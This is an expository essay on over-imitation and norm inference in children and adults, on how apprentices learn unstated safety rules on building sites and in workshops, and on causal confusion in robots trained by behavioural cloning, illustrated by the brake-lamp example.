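Children who can recognise a goal often copy far more than the goal requires. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005), a person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, where it only struck a barrier, and then used the stick to get a reward out through an opening in the front. Young chimpanzees copied the poking when the box was opaque. When the box was transparent, they could see the barrier and went straight for the reward. Children aged 3 and 4 copied the poking with both boxes.

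Psychologists use the term "over-imitation" for copying actions that visibly contribute nothing to the outcome. Schleihauf, Hoehl and Nielsen (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, report that studies of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans have found no evidence of it. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the chimpanzees were watching a member of another species. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, also warn against using tests of captive apes and Western children to draw a sharp line between apes and people. Apes that grew up among people, for example, are better at following a pointing finger.

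Children continue to over-imitate at school age. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 on five tasks with simple objects. In one, an adult unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice with a finger and took out a toy duck. The experimenter then told the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Even so, 62% of the children copied a pointless action, such as the tapping, at least once, and older children did so more than younger ones.

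Adults over-imitate too. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook, 2012), 84 adults each watched two people get a reward out of a puzzle box. When both demonstrators included five useless actions, the adults copied an average of 3.7 of them. When one demonstrator left them out, the average fell to 1.0. Like the adults who saw both demonstrators include the useless actions, a newcomer who has watched a single cut hasn't been shown a shorter way.

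### Why copy a useless step?

Someone who copies a step might believe that it does something, want to be like the demonstrator, or think that people ought to do the task this way. These explanations lead to different predictions, and some evidence supports each.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) trained children aged 3 to 5 to spot unnecessary actions on familiar objects. The children then watched an adult use new puzzle boxes, with some useless steps included. They still copied the useless steps, and many continued under time pressure and after direct warnings. Lyons and colleagues concluded that seeing an adult do something on purpose changes what a child believes about how the object works.

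The older children whom Marsh and colleagues tested do not fit this explanation well, because tapping a lid has no hidden effect that they could be wrong about. After the tasks, the children rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly, and they rated the actions they had copied slightly sillier than the ones they had left out. Marsh and colleagues also describe a study by Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011), in which 5-year-olds said whether they were going to perform a useless action and why. Of those who then performed it, only about 10% gave a reason based on how the object worked, and the rest couldn't explain it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs may drive copying in children under five and that social reasons take over later.

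If children copy because they want to be like the demonstrator, who is present should affect what they copy. McGuigan and colleagues recount an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011) in which 4- and 5-year-olds watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left the room. The children included the useless steps only if the adult who had used them stayed. But that adult also handed them the box, so they may simply have copied whoever gave it to them. Marsh and colleagues found that children copied an average of 2.9 out of 5 useless actions after a live demonstration and 1.2 after a video. The live demonstrator had moved out of sight before the children took their turn, so they were not just performing for her.

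Adults' copying seems to depend more on the situation than on the demonstrator. In the experiment with 84 adults, which demonstrators stayed in the room made no reliable difference, although each group had only about a dozen people. McGuigan and colleagues then showed 31 students three demonstrations with useless actions and one without. On average, the students copied 3.2 of the five useless actions if four different people had given the demonstrations, and 2.4 if one person had given all three that included useless actions. An experimenter then let them think the study was over and asked them to check whether another box contained a reward. The averages dropped to 0.5 and 0.1. The students evidently knew which steps mattered, although their practice on the first box may have helped.

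Schleihauf and colleagues tested whether children copy useless actions because they want to be like the demonstrator, by making one of the demonstrators unpleasant. The participants were 89 German children aged about five and a half. While everyone was colouring, one adult tore up another's picture, and a third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Either the harmful adult or the helpful one then did four useless things before taking a marble from a transparent box: she clapped, pushed a lever on the box, tapped a rod against her palm and pressed a button on the box. She told the child to get a marble in any way the child liked, and both adults left the room. A comparison group received the box without a demonstration.

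| Useless action | No demonstration (28 children) | After the harmful adult (33) | After the helpful adult (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the lever | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Pressed the button | 11% | 67% | 82% |
| Tapped the rod | 0% | 24% | 54% |
| Clapped | 0% | 12% | 21% |

The children copied both adults. They copied the helpful one somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Schleihauf and colleagues take this as support for a two-stage account, in which children first copy anything that looks as if it might work the box, without asking why or considering who is showing them. They start to weigh social reasons once they realise there is another way to work it. The figures for the button fit the first stage well. The lever is poor evidence of copying, because half the children pushed it without having seen anyone do so.

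To test the second stage, the experiment had the other adult show the children how to get a marble without the useless actions. Copying fell in both groups. Children who had learned the long method from the helpful adult still performed more useless actions than the comparison group, but those who had learned it from the harmful adult did not reliably do so. However, a direct comparison between the two groups found no reliable difference, and neither group's copying fell significantly faster than the other's. The experiment shows that children will copy someone they have reason to dislike, but it gives only weak support for the idea that liking the adult affects how much they keep copying after they see a shorter method.

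The remaining explanation is that children think a norm applies. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) designed a test to distinguish this from a mistaken belief about causes. A model performed the same useless and useful steps with the emphasis on either the method or the result. A child who thinks the useless step works has reason to include it in both cases, but one who sees it as part of a conventional activity should find it essential mainly when the method is emphasized. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, cite research in which 3- to 6-year-olds copied more useless actions when an adult described them as a convention. They expected that seeing two people coordinate a useless action would strengthen the impression of a convention, but the 101 children in their experiment copied at similar rates after joint and individual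 demonstrations.

It is hard to tell whether a child is copying a convention or a person, because children learn conventions from people they may want to please. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, tried to separate the two with a pretend tea party. Each of 104 children aged about three and a half chose a cup, a plate, a tea and a snack. On what appeared to be a video call, an adult or a 6-year-old then recommended something less appealing, such as vegetables. Half the recommendations were about what "we always use" at tea parties at Duke, the university where the study took place, and half were about what the speaker felt like using that day. Children gave up their own choice in 28% of the trials with a norm and 19% of those with a preference. This difference was about the same whether the speaker was an adult or a child, so deference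 to adults doesn't explain it. Still, the children mostly kept their own choices, and the norm recommendations also mentioned a group that the child had just been told they belonged to.

More than one explanation is probably right. A child may press a button because buttons usually do something, and tap a lid because the demonstrator seemed to think tapping was part of the game.

Culture affects how much children copy, but not always in the same direction. Frick and colleagues cite a study by Berl and Hewlett in which children without formal schooling began to over-imitate only at seven. Schleihauf and colleagues describe another in which children in Borroloola, a remote Australian town, copied more faithfully than children in Brisbane. In the experiment with the jar, the French and Serbian children behaved alike. Some of them had also seen the adult loop the string around the jar before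 making the hook, and a third of these children copied the loop. Frick and colleagues estimate that about 60% of over-imitation studies have used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box, so it remains uncertain how often children over-imitate in ordinary life.

### From one action to a rule

People may copy an action while regarding it as a personal choice, but if they object when someone else does it differently, they seem to think that a rule applies to others too. Rakoczy and colleagues used this idea to test 2- and 3-year-olds. They taught the children simple games, then had a puppet join in and make a wrong move. The children, especially the older ones, objected and tried to teach the puppet, but they did not object when it made the same move outside the game.

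In those experiments the adult had told the children how the game went. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed the explanation and tested 64 children of about three. In one task, an adult put a wooden block on a board and pushed it with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter at the end. The child then had a turn with the objects. Then a puppet called Max, who had been "asleep" during the demonstration, put the block on the board and tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter. Max got the same result, so any objection from the child had to be about his method.

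Schmidt and colleagues varied two features of the demonstration. The adult either sat with the child, using the child's name and making eye contact, or was a stranger who worked at a separate table and ignored everyone. The adult also seemed either to know the objects well or to be improvising with them. Each combination had 16 children. Children objected to what Max did in an average of 2.5 of their four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.1 when the adult had seemed to be improvising. Whether the adult had addressed them made no difference. Among children who only overheard and saw a stranger who seemed to know the objects, 14 of 16 objected at least once.

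Interpreting these numbers requires knowing what counted as an objection. Coders watched videos of each task and looked for two kinds of protest. In normative protest, the child used the language of rules, for example by telling Max that it did not go like that or that he must use a certain object. The other kind included orders such as "Take the thing!", pointing at an object Max had left out, and complaining about him to the adult. Vague signs of disapproval did not count. The main analysis combined the two kinds, so it includes children who never mentioned a rule. A child who says "Take the thing!" may only want Max to join in.

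Comparing confident with improvising adults makes some of these alternatives less likely. If children simply liked the adult's method better, they should have objected equally in both cases. They also weren't just defending what they had done, because even when they had copied the adult fully, they protested in about 70% of tasks after a confident demonstration and 42% after an improvised one.

Before the main tasks, the children had seen Max make obvious mistakes, such as trying to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and the experimenters had encouraged them to help him. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put the children on the lookout for errors, which would increase protest after every kind of demonstration. Protest also doesn't show which rule the child has in mind. A child who objects to tipping the board might think that everyone must use the suction cup, that nobody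 may lift the board, or that the game must be played this way at this table.

A lack of protest is no easier to interpret. At the end of the tea party, Li and colleagues had a puppet ignore the recommendations, and children objected only 6% of the time, although norms had influenced their own choices. They may have thought that the rule didn't apply to the puppet, or that breaking it wasn't worth objecting to.

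In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler and colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred norms even when an adult had given no sign of one in words or behaviour, and enforced these norms on others. The only clue was that the adult had acted on purpose. The paper calls such children "promiscuous normativists", and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* notes that they find rules "where adults see none". Something similar may begin by eighteen months. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (2019), Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello taught infants a simple game-like action, and the infants corrected people who did it differently. At that age they may only be showing a partner how "we" do it, without any idea of a rule for everybody.

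### Who has to follow the rule?

A learner who has inferred a rule still has to decide whom it covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people decide this from a few cases. They showed 480 adults a cartoon island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two groups. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each said to be breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

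The answer should depend on the size of the group from which the four came. Suppose that one group makes up a share β of the population. If the rule covers only that group, all examples of violations must come from it. If the rule covers everyone, and the examples are a random sample of violations, each has only a probability β of coming from that group. After n examples from the same group, the odds in favour of the narrow rule have therefore grown by a factor of

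(1/β)ⁿ

When the narrow rule covers a group that makes up 20% of the population, one example from that group multiplies the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one by 5, and four examples multiply them by 625. When the group makes up 80%, four examples multiply the odds by only about 2.4. The probabilities calculated below assume that the two rules were equally likely before any examples were seen.

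| Share of the population in the sampled group | Odds for a narrow rule after one example | After four examples | Calculated probability of a broad rule after four | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 1.25 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the right direction, but they applied the rule broadly much more often than the calculation warrants. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. If the calculation otherwise describes people's thinking well, that cannot be the whole explanation, because matching the adults' answers would require initial odds for a broad rule of about 240 to 1 in the first row but only about 2 to 1 in the last. People seem to notice a suspicious pattern in the examples but give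 it much less weight than the calculation does.

Young children were more inclined to infer broad rules. Partington and colleagues gave a version of the task to 120 children aged 5 to 8. When the examples came from the 20% minority, 66% of judgments by 5- and 6-year-olds extended the rule to the other group, compared with 38% of those by 7- and 8-year-olds. The wording of the evidence also matters. In earlier research that Partington and colleagues describe, experimenters told children that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another. Most of the children said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

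The newcomer at the saw has a harder problem than the people judging the islanders, who knew there was a rule and saw four labelled violations. He has seen only one example of what may be compliance with a rule. The calculation also works only if the examples are a random sample. If the shop assigned him to watch a joiner, he would have seen a joiner use the push stick whether the rule covered joiners, everyone in the building or nobody.

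### Rules that nobody made

A newcomer who interpreted the joiner's cut as three-year-olds interpret a confident adult's actions would learn that the glasses, the guard and the push stick are compulsory, without seeing an accident or hearing an explanation. He could resolve the ambiguity that the learners in the mathematical examples could not, by assuming that people who know what they are doing are following rules. The same assumption would also lead him to think that he must stand to the left and hum. In the 2011 experiment, the adult who seemed to know the objects hummed at each step as one of the signs of familiarity.

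Adults are more selective than this, as the students with the second puzzle box showed. But a mistaken rule can survive if people act on it. If the newcomer hums at the saw and later scolds a trainee for not humming, humming is starting to become a real norm in the shop, even though the joiner hummed only because he had a tune in his head.

Copying everything at first is still reasonable when useless steps take little time or effort and the learner can't yet tell which they are. Schleihauf and colleagues call a version of this idea "copy first, refine second". Refining often means dropping steps that turn out to be unnecessary. In their experiment, after five-year-olds saw one demonstration of a shorter method, the estimated probability that they would perform each useless action fell from 44% to 18%.

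That is the right lesson for a puzzle box, because the button does nothing. But at the saw, a newcomer may watch a colleague push a board through by hand and get the same clean 8-centimetre strip with one step fewer. If he then refines his technique as the children did, he will drop the push stick, which protects his hands, along with the humming.

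## How do apprentices learn safety rules that nobody states?

A newcomer who sees a colleague feed a board through the saw by hand may reasonably conclude that the push stick is optional. In a workshop, someone may soon correct him, by shouting at him the first time he cuts without one or by telling him over lunch about a man who lost two fingers. Trades rely on moments like these, spread over years, to pass on the rules that a demonstration leaves out. But apprentices also keep watching and learning from the colleague who cuts by hand.

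### What experts can't say, and what they don't

Some of what a joiner knows is hard to state as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering into each wobble. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and knowing it would not help a beginner to ride.

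In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins reported something similar among physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody got one working from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. In a 2001 article about another experiment, he noted that a visitor to a laboratory can pick up a habit essential to the result from the host without either person realising that it matters. A newcomer who copies the joiner's stance could learn a precaution this way, even if the joiner has forgotten why he stands there.

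In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins gave several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Some of it is in the body, such as the feel of a board starting to bind against the blade. Some of it comes only from living among other people, such as a sense of when a foreman will let a rule slide. But experts could easily explain much of what they leave unsaid. They may want to keep it secret, or they may not realise that the learner doesn't know it.

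Safety rules often go unsaid because experts assume that everyone knows them. *Challenges in Residential Fall Prevention* (Lipscomb, Dale and colleagues, 2008) describes five focus groups with 36 apprentice carpenters in St. Louis, Missouri. The apprentices said that journeymen (qualified carpenters) assumed beginners could set up a ladder, which would have taken a few minutes to explain.

### Starting at the edge

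Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued in *Situated Learning* (1991) that people learn a trade by taking part in it, starting with minor tasks. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers do real work and the others accept them as belonging there, but their mistakes do little damage. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, learned to finish garments before they learned to sew them, and to sew before they cut out the cloth. A tailor can unpick a crooked hem, but cutting the cloth wrongly wastes it.

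After fieldwork on Italian building sites, Silvia Gherardi and Davide Nicolini argued in *Learning the Trade* (2002) that newcomers learn safety as part of becoming competent at the job, not as a separate subject. With Francesca Odella, they had earlier used the term "situated curriculum" for the sequence of tasks and opportunities through which newcomers learn in a particular workplace, usually without anyone having planned it as teaching.

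Newcomers may not find one agreed set of safety rules to learn. Gherardi and Nicolini (2002), in *Learning In A Constellation of Interconnected Practices*, compared how engineers, site foremen and main contractors at a building firm explained accidents. According to Hislop (2006), in *Taking Account of Structure*, each group's view of safety reflected its daily work, and the three groups reached only a fragile agreement.

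Crews on the St. Louis housing sites often gave beginners dangerous work before they had seen how others handled the danger. Most of the apprentices had worked at heights from the start, sometimes before the school had taught them about the hazards. When crews set roof trusses, the triangular frames that support a roof, they often sent the most junior person up to walk along the top. One apprentice explained that beginners get the jobs they can't mess up. The tailors in Liberia also gave beginners jobs that were hard to spoil, but those jobs carried no risk of a fall.

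Some employers give newcomers hardly any peripheral stage. Grytnes, Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Safety learning among young newly employed workers in three sectors*, followed 33 young Danes through their first three months in metalworking, elderly care and supermarkets. They spent 39 days observing at 17 workplaces and held 95 interviews with the newcomers, their colleagues and their managers. The workers who knew least when they arrived got the least training. Apprentices in elderly care shadowed an experienced colleague and gradually took on harder tasks, but unskilled temporary staff had only two or three days of this. One of them, on her second day, was taking an elderly man to his room when she realised that she didn't know what he could do by himself. In a discount supermarket, a colleague who had worked there for a week introduced a new employee to the baler, a machine that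 compresses cardboard, by telling her to press the yellow button.

### Seeing the job many times

Newcomers who are allowed near the work can watch it over and over. The metalworking supervisors in Denmark called their method "watch and learn", and new apprentices began by observing. In St. Louis, apprentices spent about two weeks in every six months at school and the rest on site.

Repetition can make a precaution seem like an ordinary part of the job. One St. Louis apprentice described a crew that had the railings up by the time it finished the second floor and the walls. A beginner on that crew could learn to put up railings without anyone mentioning falls.

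But an apprentice who stays with one crew can't easily tell its habits from the rules of the trade, just as someone who has seen only narrow boards being cut can't tell what the joiner would do with a wide one. Moving to a different crew helps. In *Health and Safety for Canadian Youth in Trades*, Raykov and Taylor (2013) surveyed 173 people who had started apprenticeships while at high school, and drew on interviews with 40 former apprentices. One interviewee, a millwright (someone who installs and repairs industrial machinery), had asked for training in working inside tanks and other confined spaces and was told that none existed. After changing employers, the millwright received a full day of this training on the second day of the new job.

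### Correction on the spot

Correction is especially useful for learning prohibitions, because a newcomer who has only watched correct cuts has never seen anyone object to a wrong one. Once he starts working, others can correct his mistakes. If he walks up to the blade wearing gloves, he will learn that gloves are forbidden, provided that somebody is watching and cares enough to stop him.

Some apprentices had workmates who told them the safety rules. In St. Louis, journeymen told them to open a leaning stepladder properly, or to nail down a brace before anyone walked on the structure. One apprentice's crew had never had an accident and watched him constantly to prevent one. In Denmark, a metalworking apprentice said that colleagues still reminded him to wear glasses at the grinder, and not to wear a T-shirt that could melt, although he had used the machine "a thousand times" at school.

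There is some evidence that having experienced people around reduces accidents. Kaskutas, Dale and colleagues (2010), in *Fall prevention among apprentice carpenters*, surveyed 1,025 apprentices and found that 16% had fallen from a height in the past year. Falls were more common on crews with fewer senior carpenters to act as mentors, and among apprentices who reported more unsafe behaviour by their workmates. This was a single survey, so it can't establish what caused the falls. Apprentices who had fallen may also have become quicker to notice their workmates' unsafe behaviour.

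What supervisors say matters, as well as how often they say it. *Situated Learning* (2022), an Australian study that shares its title with Lave and Wenger's book, used interviews with 30 construction apprentices and 11 supervisors to examine how the two groups talk to each other. It concluded that these conversations affect what apprentices learn about risk and how much risk they come to accept.

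Crews also correct people for being too careful. The St. Louis apprentices described a beginner whose workmates ridiculed him for marking where his nails would go before driving them. He would have learned how fast the crew expected him to work as clearly as another apprentice learned to open the stepladder.

### Accidents and the stories about them

Stories let an apprentice learn from far more experience than his own. At the US rate of roughly one blade injury a year for every 330 table saws, a joiner who hears about any injuries on 20 saws over ten years has about a 45% chance of hearing of at least one. He could then tell every newcomer about it, and they would learn what the push stick is for without being injured themselves.

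In the survey by Kaskutas and colleagues, 51% of apprentices knew someone who had fallen from a height at work. One apprentice told Lipscomb and colleagues that people learn to prevent falls mainly by seeing someone fall, and that even hearing about a workmate's fall makes people more careful. The apprentices also liked instructors who used real stories to explain safety rules.

None of this proves that stories change what people do. The apprentices in the larger survey still knew little about preventing falls. Most of their falls were from ladders, yet they considered ladders a low risk. Perhaps a story about one bad fall has little effect on someone who climbs a ladder safely dozens of times a day.

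A near miss could teach the same lesson with less harm, but the learner may need help to understand it. One beginner in St. Louis had a ladder slip out from under him before a journeyman showed him how to set it up. From the slip alone, he could have learned that he had done something wrong, but not whether the problem was the angle, the ground or the way he climbed. More recently, *Attitudes, needs, and opportunities for training on musculoskeletal disorder risk reduction* (2025) reported on interviews with eight masonry instructors, who described how masons' own experiences of muscle injury had changed the way they worked. Both accounts depend on what people remembered, and neither indicates how many near misses taught nobody anything.

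Stories and near misses are much less useful for harm that develops slowly. Nobody sees a chemical damage someone's lungs, so there is no incident to talk about afterwards. Raykov and Taylor found that most of the young people they interviewed seemed unaware of the long-term dangers of their work. A hairdresser said she no longer smelled the chemicals she used, and that her classes had taught her nothing about their effects.

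Employers can also keep stories of injuries from reaching apprentices on other sites by discouraging workers from reporting them. A pipefitter told Raykov and Taylor that he had gashed his arm when he dropped a pipe on it, and that his employer didn't want him to file a report because it would look bad. Some St. Louis contractors held cash draws if nobody lost working time to an accident for three months, and the apprentices said that such schemes pressured them not to report injuries.

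### Asking the supervisor

Asking is often the quickest way to learn an unstated rule, but the learner has to realise there is something to ask. In one of the Danish metalworking firms, an apprentice watched from behind a journeyman who was drilling into a stainless steel bracket with a small grinder. The journeyman wore no gloves, glasses or mask, and kept his head close to the work. A researcher noticed the smell of burnt metal. The journeyman remarked that stainless steel was dangerous because it gave off tiny particles. When asked about ventilation, he pointed to a pipe at the other end of the bench and said they were not good at using it. The apprentice might not have learned what the pipe was for just by watching him.

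Apprentices have reasons not to ask questions. Some in St. Louis had gathered that they shouldn't ask for instruction on site, and they learned more from apprentices slightly further on in their training. One group said that journeymen would teach apprentices once they had shown that they turned up and worked hard. *Conversations about life, health, and safety* (Lingard, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which supervisors who wanted to get the job done silenced young workers' questions. It also cites another study in which young people were more likely to work unsafely if their supervisors seemed unapproachable or didn't listen.

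Lingard and colleagues tried to make these conversations easier with a computer game for Australian construction apprentices. Players make decisions for both the apprentice and the supervisor in three difficult situations, according to a 2024 summary from RMIT University. The apprentices played for about 25 minutes and then discussed their choices. Before playing, 294 of them completed a survey, and 189 completed another a month later. The researchers compared each apprentice's answers before and after and found only one reliable change, in confidence in talking to supervisors about work tasks. Many apprentices had scored themselves so high at the start that they had little room to improve.

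A further analysis found that confident apprentices were more likely to speak up after playing the game than before. The game may have helped, but all the apprentices played it, so the change might have come from another month at work. The survey also relied on what apprentices said about their own behaviour. Depending on the scenario, between 36% and 55% of them said that something similar had happened to them or a friend.

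### The crew's practice is also a demonstration

The apprentice at the grinder had learned that the dust was dangerous and that a skilled man didn't bother with the ventilation. Grytnes and colleagues observed the same kind of conflict in a supermarket. A manager told a new employee to use a trolley so that she wouldn't have to lift heavy boxes. Later he came to help her and lifted two heavy boxes of nectarines off the floor himself, and nobody mentioned the trolley. His demonstration contradicted his rule, and she could see that lifting by hand filled the shelves faster.

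The St. Louis apprentices knew that work on site differed from what they were taught at school. They often worked from a plank hung between two ladders, which they raised as the work got higher. They knew they should use a third ladder to get on and off the plank, but said that nobody did and that crews often didn't have one. One apprentice recalled learning the correct method at school and thinking "that ain't the way we're doing it out in the field". Even safety talks on site could undermine the rules. Some presenters began by saying they knew the crew didn't do it this way, and the apprentices learned from this that nobody expected them to change.

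Apprentices can also miss a hazard when nobody takes precautions against it. When the researchers asked what might cause a fall, the apprentices mentioned trusses, roofs, ladders, mud and ice, but not open stairwells, window openings or unprotected edges. They may have got used to working beside these openings and edges. Some had never seen a safety harness on site, and one said this made him feel that harnesses were not available.

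Experience can make an unsafe method look safe. Suppose again that one hand-fed cut in 10,000 ends in injury. An apprentice who watches 1,000 such cuts has about a 90% chance of seeing no injury. He has heard at school that the method is dangerous, but he may trust what he has seen over what he has heard. Learners usually should, but 1,000 cuts are far too few to judge such a small risk.

Sociologists use the term "normalisation of deviance" for a group coming to treat its departures from a safety rule as normal. The term usually describes people who knew the rule and gradually stopped following it. Grytnes and colleagues point out that newcomers often learn the unsafe practice first, with no safer standard to compare it to, and hear about the danger later, if at all.

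A watcher may also misread an experienced worker's calm. *’Not exactly by the book’*, based on ten months of fieldwork with Danish carpentry apprentices, describes how they deliberately put danger out of their minds. They believed that thinking about it would make them unsure of themselves and therefore make the job less safe. Someone watching them couldn't tell whether they thought the work was safe or were trying not to think about the danger.

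Crews can discourage risk as well as encourage it. Baarts (2009) worked as an apprentice on a building site and reports in *Collective individualism* that workers accepted one another's independence and self-confidence only as long as these didn't threaten the group's solidarity. An apprentice learns careful habits from a crew in the same way as unsafe shortcuts.

### Do apprentices not know the rule, or not dare to follow it?

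In *Voluntarily Put Themselves in Harm's Way*, Paap (2003) disputes that these breaches are a failure of learning. Paap uses ethnographic research in the construction industry to distinguish official safety policies from the rules that actually govern the work, which balance speed against acceptable losses. On this view, what looks like a reckless culture among workers is a response to how the industry is organised, and an apprentice who skips a precaution has learned the real rules correctly. Hislop similarly criticises Gherardi and Nicolini's research for attending closely to conversations on site while neglecting the wider social structures that shape them.

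Plenty of evidence supports this view. The apprentices who climbed without the third ladder had learned the correct method and could describe it, so teaching it to them again would have done little good. One St. Louis apprentice was laid off after telling his foreman that he wouldn't go up on a structure. Another kept quiet for his first couple of years because beginners were easy to replace, but spoke up once he felt that his job was secure. Apprentices also described contractors who wouldn't allow toe boards, which stop people from sliding off a roof, because fitting them took too long.

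A comparison between Sweden and Denmark suggests that it matters whether a trainee is a student or an employee. In Sweden, young people training in construction remain students while they work at a company, and the school shares responsibility for their safety. In Denmark, the company employs them as apprentices and is responsible for their safety while they are there. For *Apprentice or Student?*, Grytnes, Grill and colleagues (2017) surveyed trainees in both countries, analysed the answers of 960 who had worked at a company, and interviewed 30 students and 15 teachers.

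| Average rating by trainees | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Priority that teachers give to safety (1 to 6) | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Priority that company supervisors give to safety (1 to 6) | 4.00 | 4.42 |
| Gap between school methods and company methods (1 to 7) | 4.38 | 3.74 |

The Swedish and Danish students rated their teachers about equally, but the Danes thought their company supervisors cared less about safety, and they saw a wider gap between school and work. In the interviews, a Swedish student said he refused to go on roofs unless the company put up proper scaffolding. Swedish teachers described themselves as the students' advocates, and one promised to come straight away if a student felt pressured into something unsafe. A Danish apprentice who was coughing from insulation dust had to ask several times for a mask. He insisted on having one, but thought others would put up with the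 dust to keep their apprenticeships.

The difference in status may not be the whole explanation. Swedish schools can choose which companies to send students to, so their students may have worked at safer ones. Danish trainees also take a separate safety course, which might make them more aware of what companies do wrong. The researchers note that Denmark's rate of fatal injuries in construction is about 40% higher than Sweden's, but those rates cover all construction workers, and the gap could have many causes. In both countries, trainees ranked their company supervisor and co-workers above their teachers as influences on becoming skilled.

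Pressure can't explain every case either, because some apprentices don't recognize a hazard such as an open stairwell. The carpenters in the large survey scored poorly on knowledge of fall prevention, and the hairdresser didn't know what the chemicals might do to her. Among the former apprentices Raykov and Taylor studied, some didn't know about a danger, while others knew but kept quiet because they needed the job. A fifth of the group had missed work because of an injury.

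The two explanations also reinforce each other. Suppose a journeyman leaves out the third ladder because he has an hour to finish the wall. He knows he is taking a risk, but the beginner beside him sees only two ladders and a job well done. If the beginner later teaches someone else to work this way when there is no deadline, a shortcut first taken under pressure has become the normal method.

### Comparing an apprentice with a machine

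Apprentices who learn unstated safety rules do so through months of correction and by hearing about other people's injuries. The St. Louis programme lasts four years. Comparing a qualified carpenter with a robot that has watched one video is therefore a poor way to judge which of them learns better from a demonstration. A fairer test would give the carpenter a single demonstration in an unfamiliar trade, or give the robot a comparable history of mistakes, warnings and explanations.

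Human apprentices also learn safety less well than it might seem. About one in six of the apprentices in the carpentry survey had fallen within a year, despite training at school and on the job. A machine that learned only from recordings of their crews would probably pick up the crews' shortcuts, and more recordings of the same crews would not fix this.

The apprentice would still have one advantage over a policy trained only to reproduce the crew's movements. The carpenter who kept quiet for two years knew that the crew should be working more safely, and he said so once he was in a position to. The policy has no separate record of the safe method, so it would keep working the same way after the deadline had passed and the third ladder had arrived.

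## Why do robots act on the wrong cues after learning from demonstrations?

A policy trained by behavioural cloning may rely on whatever in the recording best predicts the demonstrator's actions, even if it did not cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion. For example, when a joiner pushes a board into a saw blade, the pitch of the motor drops, so a policy with access to a microphone can predict most of his pushing from the pitch. But when the robot starts its own cut, the motor is running freely and its pitch is high, so a policy that pushes only when the pitch is low will never push.

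### The lamp on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. One policy learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up when the driver brakes. A second policy learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the lamp is lit.

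Suppose a recording has 100 frames and the driver brakes once, for a pedestrian, in frames 41 to 50. The camera takes each frame just before the driver acts, so the brake lamp shows whether he was braking one frame earlier.

| Frames | Lamp | Driver | "Brake if the lamp is lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Off | Does not brake | Right |
| 41 | Off | Brakes | Wrong |
| 42–50 | Lit | Brakes | Right |
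| 51 | Lit | Does not brake | Wrong |
| 52–100 | Off | Does not brake | Right |

The lamp rule matches the driver in 98 frames, and never braking matches in 90. Yet a car that follows the lamp rule will never start to brake, because the lamp lights up only after braking has begun. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges three frames would match in only 97, so training that only counted matches would select the lamp rule. The only evidence against the lamp rule is in frames 41 and 51, and only frame 41 shows when to start braking.

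Engineers usually check a policy by testing its predictions on recordings held back from training. A policy that brakes whenever the brake lamp is lit passes this test, because the driver's braking lit the lamp in those recordings too. Once the policy is driving, the lamp lights only when the policy itself brakes, so the policy has no cue to start braking.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two policies of the same design on the same demonstrations, but gave only one of them the demonstrator's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number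 among the measurements, and the other policy received random noise in its place. In the games, it was a small digit in the corner of the screen, and the other policy received the ordinary screen.

Seeing the previous action made the policies worse. In Pong, the score fell from 15.0 to −4.0, even though the policy that saw the previous action better predicted held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, some of these policies caught up, but others never did. The improvement makes sense if the useful evidence lies in the few frames where the demonstrator changes what he is doing, because more demonstrations contain more of those frames.

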